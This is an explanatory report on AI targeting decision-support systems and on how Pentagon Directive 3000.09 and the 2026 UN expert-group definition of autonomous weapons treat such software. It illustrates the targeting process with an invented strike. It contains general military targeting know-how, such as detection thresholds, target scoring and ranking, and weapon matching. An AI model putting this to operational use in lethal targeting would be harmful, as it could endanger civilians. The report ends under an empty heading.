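# AI that advises on military targets, and the rules on autonomous weapons

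## What targeting decision-support AI does before an attack

A military decision-support system is software that gives people information, predictions or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Armed forces use such systems for many purposes, including supply, maintenance and war games. In targeting, the software helps staff find and rank possible targets, choose weapons to attack them, and estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. People approve the attack, and a separate weapon carries it out. The best-known examples are Lavender and the Gospel, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, and the US military's Maven Smart System.

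Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early ones ran on decision trees that specialists built by hand. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) define such a system broadly, as a model-based set of procedures for processing data and judgments, used to help decision-makers at any level of command with problems that have no fully fixed method of solution. Even a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed can serve as a decision-support system. Machine learning adds rules that no programmer wrote, which the software derives from statistical patterns in large amounts of past data. People often find it hard to trace how this software got from input to output.

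Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the systems by function. Descriptive systems collect and organize past data, such as sightings of every truck that drones filmed this week. Predictive systems forecast, for instance, where those trucks will be tomorrow. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action, such as striking one truck tonight with a particular missile. A single system can do all three.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) sets stricter criteria for AI-enabled decision-support systems. By its criteria, a system has to take in many types of data, generate insights for each user's role, let users build their own displays, automate steps that carry out a decision, share its knowledge base with others, and connect directly to existing military systems. The automated steps include writing target-assignment messages and sending them to units. Software that does this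 goes slightly beyond giving advice, even though a person made the decision in the message.

### How it differs from a weapon, a fire-control computer and a database

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. (Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines it in nearly the same words.) *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes these weapons from decision-support systems by who makes the particular decision. People using an autonomous weapon decide beforehand in general terms, for example on a type of target, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it encounters, whereas the user of a decision-support system decides about a specific building or person. Errors also lead to harm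 differently. If an autonomous weapon wrongly identifies a civilian as a combatant, a false positive, it attacks unless something prevents it. The same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

A fire-control computer is used after a gunner or pilot has chosen the target. It calculates how to aim and when to fire so that the shell or missile hits the target, but it does not help decide whether to attack.

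An ordinary database returns the records that people put into it and makes no inferences or recommendations. The boundary between such a database and decision-support AI is thin, since software that filters records and highlights the "relevant" ones already affects what an analyst looks at. In their targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff treat target databases as part of "targeting automation" and class all of it as decision-support technology.

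Changing a setting can turn some equipment from decision support into an autonomous weapon. In the manual mode of the Patriot air-defense missile system, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the right label for a system can depend on how a force configures and commands it, as well as on what the machine is.

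### One target from first image to damage report

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development and prioritization, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. The phases overlap and repeat. Other countries' versions differ in detail, but a single invented example can illustrate most of them.

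Suppose rockets have been hitting an army's bases from somewhere near a town, and a general orders the staff to stop them. Setting such a goal is the first phase of targeting, and people do it. Blanchard and Bruun regard meaningful AI support for this phase as more an aspiration than a fact.

Drones and satellites then photograph the town while other sensors pick up phone traffic. Language software can sift and synthesize intercepted communications in several languages, a use that RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defense institute, describes. A detection model, trained on images in which people marked the military vehicles, draws a box with a confidence score around anything in the new pictures that resembles a rocket truck. A box appears on an analyst's screen only if its score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. A lower threshold catches more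 real trucks but also produces more false positives. The model boxes two trucks in a walled repair yard, next door to an electrical substation. An analyst looks at the picture, agrees and keeps the detection. This small decision, which may take seconds, is the first that a person makes based on the model's output.

Next the software fuses the data, linking records from separate sources that share a place or a time. It connects the trucks, some phones that were active in the yard on the nights of the launches, and an informant's report of metal tubes. The analyst now has one entry on a map instead of a dozen records. The combined entry is stronger evidence than any one record, as long as the sources are independent. If the informant was repeating a rumor that the army had also heard in an intercepted phone call, the software has counted the rumor twice.

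One of the phones belongs to a man who visits the yard every few days. Scoring software compares his calls, contacts and movements with those of people the army already believes belong to the armed group, and gives him a score. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a similar program called Skynet, in which the US National Security Agency reportedly used phone metadata from Pakistan to score people on their patterns of travel and contact, in order to find couriers for terrorist organizations. The scores informed drone strikes, though they were probably only one part of the process. A high score means that a man's habits resemble a courier's, but a mechanic who repairs trucks for anyone who pays might have the same habits.

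All of this is target generation, which means producing candidate targets, either people or places, from intelligence data. The analyst now nominates the yard and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning data and legal notes. Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, have only recently been used for this work. According to *Testing the Limits* (2026), an analysis on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, US forces used them in Iran to identify and prioritize targets. In a pilot, the US Army's 41st Field Artillery Brigade compared courses of action proposed by CamoGPT, a language model on a classified network, with those of human planners. The brigade wrote on DVIDS, a military media service, that the model quickly produced initial frameworks, while the planners contributed critical context and creative problem solving.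 *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a more modest design for Brazilian Air Force image analysts, in which the model retrieves passages of doctrine and explains the rules while the analyst makes the final decision on the target report.

In the invented case, a language model summarizes the folder's records in two paragraphs. A summary can drop the uncertainty in a record, for example by shortening "trucks of a length consistent with rocket transport" to "rocket transport trucks", and a busy officer may read only the summary.

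Ranking software places the yard fourth among sixty candidates, using weights people have set for how much each target matters to the enemy and how quickly the enemy could replace it. A draft list may hold more targets than the available forces can engage, so staffs draw a cut line across it, and targets ranked below the line will probably wait. Ranking also influences which potential targets a user sees and focuses on.

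Before the yard can join the list of valid targets, a board or similar body has to check it against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. American doctrine also provides for "vetting" by outside intelligence agencies, but makes it optional, because those agencies could not keep up if every target needed it. The legal check rests on three rules of international humanitarian law, which the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* name (the ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross):

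- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves unlawful.

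After a military lawyer advises, the board accepts the yard as a rocket store, which turns a second machine output into a human decision. The staff also check the no-strike list, which names places protected by the law or the rules of engagement, such as hospitals and schools.

Planners then match a weapon to the target. Software has long done much of this calculation. It uses the target's size, shape and hardness and the altitude and angle of the weapon's approach to calculate the likely damage or the number of weapons needed. Chatbots are a newer and less settled option. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that has advertised one for choosing munitions.

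The estimate of civilian harm is harder, in this case because of the substation. *Deciding under algorithms*, a post by Geairon on the ICRC's law blog, discusses an attack on a substation that serves both an army and a town. Without a model, planners would know that a blackout might follow but would have to guess how long it would last and how far it would spread. Software that models the load on the grid can estimate how long the power would be off, which districts would lose it, and how the water supply and hospitals would be affected. But data from a war zone tend to omit improvised repairs and informal supply routes, so the model's estimates can leave out serious harm while its scores and probabilities create what Geairon calls "illusions of control and objectivity". For the yard, the software recommends a small bomb at night and projects one civilian casualty and a low chance of a power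 cut. American doctrine forbids commanders to base the decision on such numbers alone.

The commander approves the list, rejects it or changes it. People who insist that a human decides usually mean this decision, and formally they are right. By this stage, however, the commander sees the yard only as a line on a list and a short brief, so the choice rests on the analyst's glance at the picture, the threshold somebody set for the detector, and the weights in the ranking. AI did not create this problem, since staffs condensed target folders in the same way well before language models arrived.

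An aircrew receives the order. Tracking software follows the trucks and can alert operators if one leaves. The staff confirm the identification again, and the crew releases the bomb. If the trucks had appeared without warning, the staff would have used a faster process that American officers call dynamic targeting, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The legal requirements would have been the same, but the staff would have had less time and the folder might have contained less detail.

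After a strike, software can compare new images with earlier ones, and analysts judge the damage and whether to recommend another attack. Their reports update the databases used in the next round of targeting. Even a report that accurately records a destroyed roof may not show what was under it.

### Why armed forces want these systems and why critics worry

Much of the appeal of these systems is the volume of data they can process. Nadibaidze and colleagues recount that US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video by 2019, and that people had to analyze such footage by hand before the Pentagon's Project Maven. Joseph Votel, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that he favors AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

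Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison does not show how many of the targets were correct.

Supporters also hope that this software will reduce civilian deaths. They reasonably argue that a staff with a better map of hospitals, pumps and power lines can choose a different weapon or time, or leave the target alone, and that software does not get tired at the end of a night shift. But in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm.

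The ICRC worries that AI will increase the pace and scale of war, that its outputs are unreliable and hard to predict, and that people will rely on them too heavily. An enemy can also tamper with the data or deceive the sensors. Soldiers knew of the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, before the current systems existed. In 2018, for example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that a planner might use an automatic weather feed without knowing its weaknesses or whether a weather specialist had reviewed it, and so make a risky targeting decision based on inaccurate or expired information.

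Even correct targets can add up to a bad strategy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, who thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens its user's judgment. They see many cases in which the software appears to weaken that judgment.

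## What Directive 3000.09 covers and leaves out

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In the invented strike on the repair yard, the directive would apply to the bomb, assuming it was guided, but probably not to the software that spotted the trucks, scored the man with the phone and ranked the yard fourth among sixty candidates. The directive's scope depends on the definition of "weapon system", which it leaves to a separate dictionary.

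### From the 2012 policy to an overdue revision

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it a decade later, recalls that people had badly misunderstood the original. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy banned autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also rewrote the directive because its directives come up for review every ten years, and because the war in Ukraine had shown that jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, which makes a weapon that can finish its mission alone more useful.

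The new version took effect on January 25, 2023. Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim was "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon". According to another Breaking Defense article, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 without adding any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Much of the added length is a flow chart, a set of ethical principles for AI, and provisions for a working group that advises on reviews.

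The definition of an autonomous weapon system hardly changed. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 wording has only "operator". The change has no obvious effect, since the new text defines an operator as a person. A more substantial change is the requirement that a weapon's technologies and data sources be transparent, auditable and explainable to the people who work with them. Paul Scharre marks this requirement as new in his line-by-line notes for the think tank CNAS (2023). It would be a demanding standard for a target list that combines phone records with drone video, if the directive applied to target lists.

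A further revision is late. A presidential memorandum in mid-2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. By early December the Pentagon had published no new text. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo with a timetable for a new command that will bring the military's scattered drone programs together by October 2027. None of the deadlines Vincent reports is for the directive. An unpublished revision may exist, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

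### What the directive requires, and the missing human in the loop

The directive binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system in the department to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each system must also pass the testing prescribed in Section 3 and have controls that trained operators can understand, and lawyers must review it before the department buys or modifies it.

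Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the department's research chief for the first review and its acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

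The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles. Observers disagree about how burdensome the review is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the process "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz describes it as a simple checklist based on rules that already existed.

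The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in Directive 3000.09, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. Many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe that the directive requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each use of force. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

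Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. When more missiles approach than a person can track, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it fires without further human approval. People exercise judgment when a commander authorizes the gun's use and when the operator turns on that mode. Horowitz also imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its own target after launch and can't be called back. In his view, the decisions to authorize and launch it would still supply the human judgment that the directive requires.

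Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for approving fully autonomous offensive weapons and leaves senior officials free to approve them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls it natural to read the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorize such weapons, but the text does not support even that limited claim.

A human-in-the-loop rule would do little about advisory software, because a commander who reads and approves a target list is already in the loop, however carelessly they read it. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" could require more, such as enough time to look at the evidence, but the department has never defined the phrase. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment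 in which a weapon operates.

### The same software inside and outside a weapon

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Five of its seven exclusions are for cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, and unexploded ordnance. The sixth is for unarmed platforms, so the directive does not cover a surveillance drone even if software on board picks out rocket trucks. The seventh, paragraph 1.1.b(7), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems".

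That paragraph matters because the rest of the vocabulary fits advisory software rather well. The Department of Defense defines target selection as "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Software that produces a list of buildings to bomb does something very close to this. The Pentagon also ordinarily treats selection as part of staff work. The *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines targeting as the process of "selecting and prioritizing targets" and matching a response to them. But under Directive 3000.09, how much selecting software does matters only if it belongs to a weapon system.

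If the advisory AI is part of a weapon system, Directive 3000.09 classes that system as semi-autonomous when it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The software may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition at the end of its flight, but the operator must keep control over selecting targets.

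Whether the directive covers the detection model from the repair-yard example, which draws boxes around rocket trucks, depends on where the model is used. In a tank, it draws the boxes in the gunner's sight, which is a semi-autonomous function, so the directive applies. On a headquarters server, it draws the same boxes on satellite pictures for an analyst, and the directive appears not to apply. Yet the commander at headquarters may see only a line on a list, and so have less independent evidence than the gunner, who can look at the truck directly. An error at headquarters can also spread further, since one server may supply targets to many units.

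This is odd, but it follows from the directive's purpose, which was to reduce the chance that a weapon fails and attacks something its users did not intend. The drafters were less concerned with how users decide to attack.

### Two readings of "weapon system"

The directive's glossary refers readers to the Pentagon dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system". NIST's *Weapons System*, a glossary page of the US standards agency, reproduces the wording from an earlier edition of the dictionary. It defines a weapon system as at least one weapon plus everything "required for self-sufficiency", including "related equipment, materials, services, personnel" and, where relevant, the means of getting the weapon to where forces use it. The current edition dates from December 2025, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*. Any change to the dictionary entry could alter what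 Directive 3000.09 covers without an amendment to the directive.

On a narrow reading, a weapon system is a munition, the vehicle or launcher that carries it, and whatever the two need to work. A program that produces target lists is then a separate intelligence tool, which paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes. On a broad reading, the program is "related equipment" and the analysts are "personnel", so both are part of one weapon system that also includes the aircraft and the bombs.

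The text gives the broad reading some support. The dictionary entry does not require the parts to be in one vehicle, and it includes services and people. A force that attacks hundreds of targets a day may need software to find them all, in which case the software seems necessary for self-sufficiency. The directive's definition of failure also covers human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, decoys and spoofing, all of which can corrupt a target list just as they can mislead a missile.

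The narrow reading still fits better. An aircraft with a guided bomb can attack a target that a staff found by hand, as aircraft did for decades, so a list program is seldom strictly "required". The exclusions also support the narrow reading. A separate paragraph already removes unarmed platforms, so paragraph 1.1.b(7) would be nearly redundant unless it covered something other than vehicles, most obviously software that is not part of a weapon. The broad reading also has no natural stopping point. If a target list is part of the bomber, then the satellite that took the pictures and the weather service may be too. Horowitz, who should know what the drafters intended, says that semi-autonomous weapon systems are something like today's precision-guided weapons.

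Just Security says it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify AI agents that combine data and propose courses of action to commanders. It also suggests that autonomy may come to be mainly in the network that connects weapons, which would make it harder to apply a policy written for individual weapon systems.

The choice between the readings matters in practice, but less than critics of the directive might hope. Even on the broad reading, software that gives people target lists to approve would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, so no senior official would have to sign off on it. But it would have to meet the requirements for all semi-autonomous weapons. Its owners would have to test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, test it again after changes, and keep watching for new conditions that call for more testing. They would also have to make its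 data sources auditable and train its users in its limits. Section 3 applies however the department buys a system, which matters because the department may acquire software through faster channels than it would use for a tank.

NOTUS reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. This is wrong for AI in weapons, since Section 3 sets requirements for those systems. For AI that only advises, the claim is right only on the narrow reading.

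The broad reading would also leave a gap in what the tests measure. Their main purpose is to prevent an "unintended engagement", which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose the metal tubes in the repair yard were drainpipes, and the bomb hit the yard as the commander intended. One could call the strike unintended because the commander meant to bomb a rocket store, but it is at least as natural to say that the weapon did what its users intended and that their intention was mistaken. A test designed to show that a weapon follows its users' intentions may therefore miss a system that misinforms those users.

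It is also unclear who would choose between the readings. The directive's working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a military service or agency asks. The department must document its decision when it exempts a weapon from that review. But if a program office concludes that its software is not a weapon system, the directive does not require the office to record that conclusion or tell anyone.

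### Four cases

The table shows how the readings differ by applying each one to four systems. "Basic duties" means the requirements that apply to all semi-autonomous weapons, including the testing in Section 3.

| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A tank sight highlights vehicles, and the gunner picks one and fires | Semi-autonomous weapon: basic duties, no senior review | The same |
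| A headquarters program ranks targets, and staff plan strikes from the list | Outside the directive | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon: basic duties, no senior review |
| An officer clicks on a listed target, and an armed drone flies off and attacks it | The drone has the basic duties, and the list program has none | Drone and program together have the basic duties |
| The program sends each target to the drone with no click | Hard to sustain, for reasons given below | Autonomous weapon: senior review, unless an exemption applies |

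The tank is the easy case because the directive lists cuing among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. The case would be harder if the tank also had a mode in which the gun fired by itself at any vehicle the software recognized as hostile. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously, so the tank would normally need the review even if crews seldom used that mode.

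With the headquarters list, it is unclear who the operator is. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Read narrowly, that includes the aircrew but not the analyst at the screen. The directive's main condition for semi-autonomous weapons is that an operator selects the target, but the aircrew may only be carrying out a selection somebody else made.

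This problem begins to undermine the narrow reading in the case of the one-click drone. The drone has no crew on board, and only the officer who clicks has selected anything. The drone can be called semi-autonomous only if that officer counts as its operator, which makes the console part of the weapon system. It is then difficult to explain why the list program on the same console is not part of that system too.

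The directive also sets no minimum for how much an officer must review before clicking to select a target. Under its definitions, an officer who clicks after three seconds has selected a target, just like one who first studies the target folder for an hour. The separate duty to design for appropriate human judgment might rule out a console that encourages three-second clicks, but only if someone defines "appropriate human judgment".

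When one click approves many targets, the wording of the approval matters. An officer who approves forty particular buildings has arguably selected each one. Approving "every rocket truck in the district" is different, because under the 2023 text a general class of targets, or a specific type such as one model of tank, does not count as a "specific target group." A drone that searches for any truck of the approved type is therefore autonomous, even though an officer approved the type. Just Security finds the limits of a "specific target group" unclear and thinks that the directive's examples "could suggest" a rule against very broad categories, but the 2023 text already contains that rule.

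Just Security gives a better example of a real ambiguity. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The brigade selected a group that has since broken up, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. The same problem arises when a drone reaches the repair yard after the trucks have driven away.

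The narrow reading has a flaw that appears when the operator's click is removed. If the list program is not part of the weapon system, the drone only flies to coordinates it receives and does not select its own targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But it is not semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the target. A lethal system would fit neither category because of where its parts are located, and the drafters are very unlikely to have intended that. It is more sensible to treat the program and the drone together as an autonomous weapon system. Strangely, this means a list program outside the directive can come under it when someone changes a setting.

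The directive would still classify the system as autonomous if an officer had thirty seconds to cancel each attack. It calls such a system an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and requires senior review unless the system is defending something against incoming attack or meets another exemption. The directive also forbids commanders to modify or use a system in a way that requires senior review without getting approval first, so a regional commander could not remove the click in the field on their own authority.

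Even so, Pentagon policy does not prohibit a system that attacks without a human click. Senior officials could approve it if they were satisfied with its design, testing and legal review. They would have to check that it kept its attacks within a time and area that matched its commanders' intentions. Scharre, writing for CNAS, reads that condition as ruling out the fielding of weapons with no such limits.

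### Other Pentagon rules that reach advisory software

Software outside Directive 3000.09 is still subject to other policies. The most relevant are the department's AI Ethical Principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020 for AI in general. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The requirements that AI be traceable and reliable bear directly on target lists. Traceable means that the personnel concerned understand the technology and can audit its methods and data. Reliable means that an AI system has well-defined uses and that the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.

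On paper, then, the principles require testing for a target-list program too. But they lack the procedures that the Department of Defense established for weapons in the 2023 directive, under which named officials set standards, evaluate tests and can refuse approval. The principles are also less secure outside weapons. The directive makes them policy for weapons, but for other AI they rest on a secretary's memorandum, which a later secretary can replace. A January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and faster adoption, as NOTUS reports. Faster adoption need not conflict with the principles, but they depend on the department's willingness to enforce them.

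The Law of War Program, set out in Directive 2311.01 of July 2020, requires American forces to follow the law of war in armed conflict. It applies to the people who plan and approve a strike, whatever software they used. The official who spoke to NOTUS similarly placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on "the human operator and the chain of command". However, the program's legal reviews of new equipment cover only weapons, which raises the same uncertainty about what counts as a weapon. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 relies on the program for its own legal reviews. The underlying law would bind the United States even if the Pentagon canceled the program.

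The civilian-harm policy is in more doubt. Defense Department Instruction 3000.17, from December 2023, set out how commands should reduce, investigate and respond to civilian harm. It covers the effects of military operations, so it could apply to a bad target list as well as a faulty missile. But in 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the offices that did much of this work, and the instruction offers limited protection if few people are left to carry it out, even while it remains in force.

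The checks in joint doctrine are the closest to the daily work of targeting. They include the board's review of the repair yard before it was added to the list of valid targets, and they apply whether a person or a program proposed the target. But doctrine is weaker than a directive. Since January 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff have described doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations".

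## Whether international talks on autonomous weapons include advisory systems

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although states have discussed one at the UN in Geneva for more than ten years. In September 2026 they agreed on a working definition that covers systems that choose and attack targets without human intervention and leaves out most software that only advises. Its scope is roughly the same as that of the Pentagon's definition in Directive 3000.09. States discuss advisory software in separate, looser talks on military AI in general, which have produced no binding rules.

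### The expert group and its mandate

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of government delegations, to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could be a binding protocol or only a political statement, so states that want a treaty could work on the same text as states that oppose one. The group's mandate covered technology "in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems" and did not mention decision support.

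The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. Besides the definition, the report has elements on humanitarian law, human judgment and control, reducing risk throughout a system's life, and accountability. More than 70 states supported the group's text as a basis for negotiations. Austria was less pleased with the final version, and its delegate told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript.

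Wider military AI came up in a side event during the group's last session. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a September 1 event with "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its title.

### How the definition leaves out decision support

Paragraph 25 of the final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, in a way that causes death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyzes the report in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

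A system has to do all three things to meet the definition. The software in the repair-yard example identified two rocket trucks and arguably helped select them by ranking the yard fourth, but it could not attack the yard. An aircrew did that on a commander's order. The program is therefore outside the definition because it does not engage targets and because people intervene before any attack.

The verb "identify" was contentious. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reports that when the chair put it back into the draft, he also added a subparagraph to answer concerns that it would narrow the definition. With three verbs to satisfy, a weapon might have fallen outside the definition if a person had done part of the identifying. Under the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a system still counts as autonomous even if an operator sets the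 parameters of its targets. An officer who sends a drone to look for rocket trucks has only set parameters, so the officer's role would not exclude the drone from the definition.

Another sentence in paragraph 25, which matters more for advisory software, excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair explained this phrase shortly before the group adopted the report, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. A group is specific if the personnel have picked it out, for example one enemy formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system chooses among its members, the system is autonomous. The Pentagon's 2023 text makes nearly the same distinction.

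In the group's final week, states disagreed about how broad this exclusion should be. Ireland called it a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target gets more out of date the longer a weapon travels and searches, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose every member. Norway gave examples the next day, in a session the United Nations also transcribed. It said a vehicle with a known license plate would be a specific target and a convoy on a particular road a specific group, but three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would be neither. Israel wanted no extra condition about the moment of engagement, arguing that a human has already made the critical judgment once personnel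 have determined the target.

All of these arguments are about what happens after a person chooses a target, but advisory software affects how the person chooses. Under paragraph 25, as under the Pentagon directive, an officer who approves the repair yard merely because a program ranked it highly has still determined a specific target. Israel's argument is reasonable if the staff watched the trucks for an hour, but much weaker if they only accepted a recommendation.

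### When a network might count as a weapon

Some advisory software may still come under the definition as part of a larger system. Earlier drafts required a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. Sari explains that this suggested a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station would not have counted, because a missile battery can fire without its forecasts. The final text requires only that the components operate together. That might cover a loose network in which a sensor finds a target, a program on a distant server checks it, and the nearest weapon attacks.

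The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old, but South Africa welcomed it partly because it fits functions that a weapon performs as part of a broader set of systems. Sari thinks that sensors and software might now count merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack, and that states might then have to give them the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. He is unsure whether the drafters intended this.

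Even on this wide reading, the network has to include an autonomous weapon. As with Directive 3000.09, the classification of a target-list program would depend on what it is connected to. A program that serves only crewed aircraft would fall outside the definition, but it could come under it if the army connected it to drones that can attack by themselves.

The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A Patriot battery would then seem to count even while its crew keeps it in manual mode, because it could be switched to automatic fire. But the exclusion for targets that people have determined depends on what happens in a particular attack. The chair's explanation does not settle which test takes priority when an officer clicks on every target at a console that could also run without the clicks.

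The definition excludes software that some of the rules would suit well. Under the December 2025 draft, states should test autonomous weapons in realistic simulations, give operators understandable interfaces, teach them the systems' limits, and reduce bias in data sets. States should also prevent or limit automation bias, a measure that seems at least as useful for software that recommends targets to an analyst as for a weapon that attacks without human supervision.

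### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. It asked the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, to endorse its elements and decide on future work. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group's report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

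The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final week from the viewpoint of someone who wanted one. A clear majority initially supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the following days, its supporters offered a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and finally, at about two on Saturday morning, a mandate to negotiate an instrument of unspecified legal force. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Both had been removed by 3:30. States decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

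Accounts differ over who was to blame. Løvold and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) both hold Russia and the United States responsible for weakening the text. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) names Russia as the state that blocked formal negotiations, and according to Løvold, Russia was the state that held out on the last night. The talks, which involve 128 countries, will continue until 2028.

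Since the instrument has no settled content, a state could propose that it also cover advisory software. Any other state could block the proposal.

### Separate talks on military AI

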